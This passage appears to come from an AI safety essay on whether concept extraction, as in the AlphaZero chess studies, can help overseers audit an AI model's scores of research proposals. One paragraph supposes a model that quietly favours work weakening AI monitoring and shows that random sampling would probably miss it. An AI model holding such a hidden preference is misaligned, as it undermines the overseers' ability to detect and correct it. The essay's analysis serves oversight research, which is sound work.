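The last term is the part of the lead that the known concepts don't explain. An overseer can calculate it even if nobody knows what u represents. In the example, an overseer who understood only topic popularity would see that popularity accounted for 0.2 of the lead and that 0.4 remained unexplained.

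The arithmetic is exact, but the names given to the directions may be imprecise. For example, a direction labelled "feasibility" might also include a confident writing style. The formula also doesn't show how earlier layers produced the activations, so researchers would still need to change those activations to test what caused the score.

Overseers don't always need a complete explanation, just as managers often approve projects on incomplete information. If overseers find one unacceptable reason for a score, they can reject the proposal without learning the others. If much of the score is unexplained, they can ask for a second opinion or a small pilot experiment.

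Completeness matters most if a model might favour research that the overseer would never knowingly approve, such as work that weakens the monitoring of AI systems. Such a preference could affect very few proposals. If it affects one in 1,000, a random sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including an affected proposal. A method that looks for common, teachable patterns is poorly suited to finding it. For anyone hoping that concept extraction could make a model safe to rely on, this is the most damaging difference between chess and research.

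### What survives

Testing a model for known bad criteria carries over from chess to research almost unchanged. Researchers can probe and steer a model for topic popularity, prestige or writing style even if the model is no better than people and the criteria are neither new nor teachable. Noisy outcomes also matter less here, because the aim is to find which criteria the model uses, not whether its judgments are right. However, this can find only criteria that someone has already listed.

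The method can improve human judgement only if the model is better than the people it teaches and the field produces results soon enough to test each concept. Machine-learning experiments with clear scores are currently the best candidates. For long-term research, or for AI safety proposals whose value nobody can yet measure, the lessons could make people more confident without making them more accurate.

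The chess studies didn't attempt to explain any single decision in full. The grandmasters learned from groups of puzzles, and nobody calculated how much of AlphaZero's preference for any one move came from the extracted concept. Extracted concepts could supply part of such an explanation, but the overseer would also need to see how much of the decision they leave unexplained and the results of tests on that decision.
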